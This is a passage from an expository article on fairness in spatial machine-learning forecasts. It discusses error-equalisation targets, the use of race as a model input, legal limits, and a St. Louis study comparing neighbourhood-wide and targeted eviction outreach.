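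These experiments compare locations, not racial groups. Saxena and colleagues want researchers to measure whether a spatial correction actually reduces bias against protected groups.

### Which errors should be equal?

Researchers disagree about what a correction should equalise. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 residents, and observed demand is 200 rides in one and 50 in the other. These forecasts each meet a different target:

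| Target | Forecasts | Residuals | Percentage errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal absolute error | 190 and 40 | +10 and +10 | 5% and 20% |
| Equal percentage error | 180 and 45 | +20 and +5 | 10% and 10% |
| Zero average bias in each group | 200 and 50 | 0 and 0 | 0% and 0% |
| Equal predicted service per head | 125 and 125 | +75 and −75 | 37.5% and −150% |

When demand differs between neighbourhoods, an imperfect forecast cannot equalise both absolute and percentage error across them. An error of ten rides is 20% of demand in a neighbourhood with 50 rides and 5% in one with 200.

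If neighbourhoods differ in actual rides per resident, even a perfect forecast will predict unequal service. A model that predicts the same number of rides per resident everywhere must therefore have a nonzero average bias in at least one neighbourhood. Like FairST's penalty, equal predicted service may suit a plan for future service but not an hourly forecast.

The choice of error measure should depend on how people use the prediction. A company that divides its cars in proportion to forecasts needs similar signed percentage errors everywhere, as does a tax assessor. If each unserved rider counts equally, the number of rides the forecast misses is more relevant. Zero average bias is a useful minimum, but it allows errors to be much larger in one group than in another.

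#### Equality by making everyone worse off

A model can meet a target for equality without improving predictions for anyone. Suppose two groups of equal size have mean squared errors of 100 and 400, all from irreducible noise. Adding random errors with a variance of 300 to the first group's predictions raises its error to 400, which closes the gap but increases the average error from 250 to 400.

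Similarly, in the crop experiment, the version trained for fairness from the start, without ordinary training first, had the smallest differences between cells on the unweighted score. But its F1 was 16% lower than the ordinary network's, a kind of result Xie and colleagues call "fair but poor".

Chen, Xie and colleagues use an adjusted measure that penalises a model for performing evenly but poorly. It measures how far each location's performance is from the best average that any tested model achieved, rather than from the model's own average. On crops, the 2022 method had a slightly smaller spread than the ordinary network, 0.129 compared with 0.132, but a worse adjusted score, 0.153 compared with 0.139. A simpler safeguard is to report each group's error before and after the correction, and to reject a correction that raises one group's error without lowering another's.

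### Whether to use race as an input

A developer can use racial data in every prediction, only during training, or only to audit the finished model. SA-Net, the Chicago ride-hailing model, takes neighbourhood racial makeup as an input, while the residual-aware attention method uses no demographic data.

The argument for using race as an input is that leaving it out does not make errors equal. If the missing features are related to race, the model needs some way to tell the neighbourhoods apart. In the earlier example, a marker that was right for 90% of areas cut the smaller group's squared error by 72%. An area's racial makeup could be such a marker.

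The same example shows the main practical objection to adding race to the model. Suppose most majority-Black areas have one ride per job, but one of them has 100 jobs and two rides per job, so its true demand is 200 rides. The model without race predicts 180, and the model with race predicts 131. Residents of that area get a worse forecast because other majority-Black areas have fewer rides per job. Measuring what causes the difference, such as car ownership or access to trains, would avoid this problem.

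Saxena and colleagues argue against dropping everything related to race, because that would discard useful information. They propose treating race and location together as a single protected characteristic, so that people who are otherwise similar receive similar decisions. Where that is impractical, they would treat a low-income family's address as something the family cannot reasonably change.

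This suits decisions about people, such as loans and insurance, better than it suits forecasts. Two identical homes in different neighbourhoods can sell for very different prices, so a model that predicted the same price for both would be wrong about at least one. Saxena and colleagues accept that a definition of fairness may suit one use and not another. Jafta and colleagues similarly consider location a legitimate factor in flood insurance, where it reflects physical risk, but not a reason to lower the credit score of someone who lives in a poor neighbourhood.

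#### Legal and privacy limits

US law recognises disparate treatment, which is direct or intentional discrimination, as well as disparate impact. A lender that enters an applicant's race into a model, even to correct an error, could face a disparate treatment claim, but it could still face a disparate impact claim if it leaves race out. If regulators put less emphasis on disparate impact, as the US housing department has proposed, lenders will have less legal reason to look for unintended gaps but just as much reason to avoid using race to fix them.

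Saxena and colleagues note that decisions based on location alone are legal. Some legislators want to change that for particular industries. A bill introduced in Illinois in February 2023 would stop car insurers from using zip codes and other factors unrelated to driving. An earlier Illinois bill on zip codes failed.

Privacy rules hinder audits of neighbourhoods less than audits of individuals, because the census figures are public. Removing race from a dataset gives limited privacy if location remains, since Saxena and colleagues list race, national origin, source of income and gender among the characteristics that location can reveal.

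Auditors still need some demographic information to check whether a correction has worked. According to Jafta and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include some credit-scoring systems, to identify and reduce possible biases. One compromise is to keep race out of the model's inputs but use it to test the model and to decide which missing features to look for. This cannot remove an error if nobody finds a better feature.

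### When an error changes who is served

An error harms people only if it changes a decision. Suppose four neighbourhoods need 100, 80, 60 and 40 visits. One model underestimates each by 30% (70, 56, 42 and 28), and another underestimates each by 20 visits (80, 60, 40 and 20).

| How the city uses the forecast | 30% too low everywhere | 20 too low everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Serves the two areas with the highest forecasts | No change | No change |
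| Divides a fixed number of visits in proportion | No change | The last area's share falls from 14% to 10% |
| Serves every area with a forecast above 50 | The third area loses service | The third area loses service |

Neither error affects the ranking, but a much smaller one can if the area is near the cutoff. If the city serves two areas and the model predicts 69 visits for the second and 70 for the third, the third area gets the service instead of the second, even though the errors are only 11 and 10 visits.

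Whether a correction is worth making depends partly on whether it changes how the predictions rank. Applying the same rising curve to every prediction, as many calibration methods do, can improve accuracy without changing the ranking. Separate corrections for each group can change it. Compression towards the mean preserves the ranking if it pulls every prediction in by the same proportion, but can change it if one group's predictions shift more than another's.

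#### Eviction outreach in St. Louis

Cities can also use predictions to target individual homes or whole neighbourhoods. *Who Pays the RENT?* (Mashiat, Fowler and Das, 2025) compared these approaches for outreach workers who go door to door with information for tenants at risk of eviction. It used eviction records and risk scores for 26,770 residential properties in St. Louis City and St. Louis County. A model had classed 8.5% of these properties as high-risk.

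The neighbourhood policy ranks neighbourhoods by their recent evictions and visits every property in each. One targeted policy visits only high-risk properties, neighbourhood by neighbourhood. Another visits the properties with the highest scores first, wherever they are. Moving between properties costs one unit within a neighbourhood and more between neighbourhoods. The researchers compare the policies with a ratio:

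RENT = evictions reached by the neighbourhood policy / evictions reached by a targeted policy

A RENT below 1 means that targeting reaches more evictions for the same money. Suppose every neighbourhood has 100 properties, ten of them high-risk, and that visiting a property costs one unit and travelling between neighbourhoods costs three. Visiting every property in one neighbourhood would then cost about 103 units, enough to visit the high-risk properties in about eight neighbourhoods. In the County, 24.7% of high-risk properties and 0.5% of the others had an eviction during the test period. At those rates, the neighbourhood policy would reach about three evictions and the targeted policy about 20, which gives a RENT of 0.15. If travel between neighbourhoods cost 50 units, the targeted policy would reach only about six.

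Targeting also did better in almost all the comparisons that used the real locations. The exception was in the County, when the budget was small, travel costs were very high and workers had to visit the riskiest properties first. In one scenario, where each visit cut the chance of eviction by 30% and the budget covered three whole neighbourhoods, targeting prevented an expected 67 evictions in the County, compared with 12 under the neighbourhood policy.

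This appears to contradict a 2024 model by Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, in which individual targeting is better only when inequality between areas is low and the budget is high. Mashiat and colleagues attribute the difference partly to costs, because the earlier model leaves out travel and assumes that officials can avoid helping the best-off people in each area without paying for predictions. They also argue that eviction risk is less concentrated in St. Louis than the city's severe segregation suggests.

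Their evidence for that second explanation is weaker. They describe concentration with a parameter that runs from 0, when the riskiest properties are all together, to 1, when they are scattered at random. The St. Louis data gave values between 0.987 and 0.999. But the meaning of a given value depends on the number of properties. At 0.998, a typical property moves hundreds of places in the risk ranking, which makes the order almost random for the 600 properties in their simulation but not for the 6,200 they assumed for the City. The direct comparison of policies does not depend on this parameter.

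A policy that uses the risk scores to target only high-risk properties would miss evictions at all other properties, whatever its budget. In the City, 7.8% of high-risk properties and 0.8% of the others had an eviction. Because the others are far more numerous, these rates imply that more than half of the City's evictions were at those properties.

The study does not compare the policies by race. If the risk model under-predicted in Black neighbourhoods, properties there could fall below the cutoff and receive no visit, while a neighbourhood policy might still reach them. To check, an auditor would need to compare the share of actual evictions that each policy reaches in Black neighbourhoods and elsewhere. Equal average errors would not guarantee equal shares, because only errors that move a property across the cutoff change whether it gets a visit.
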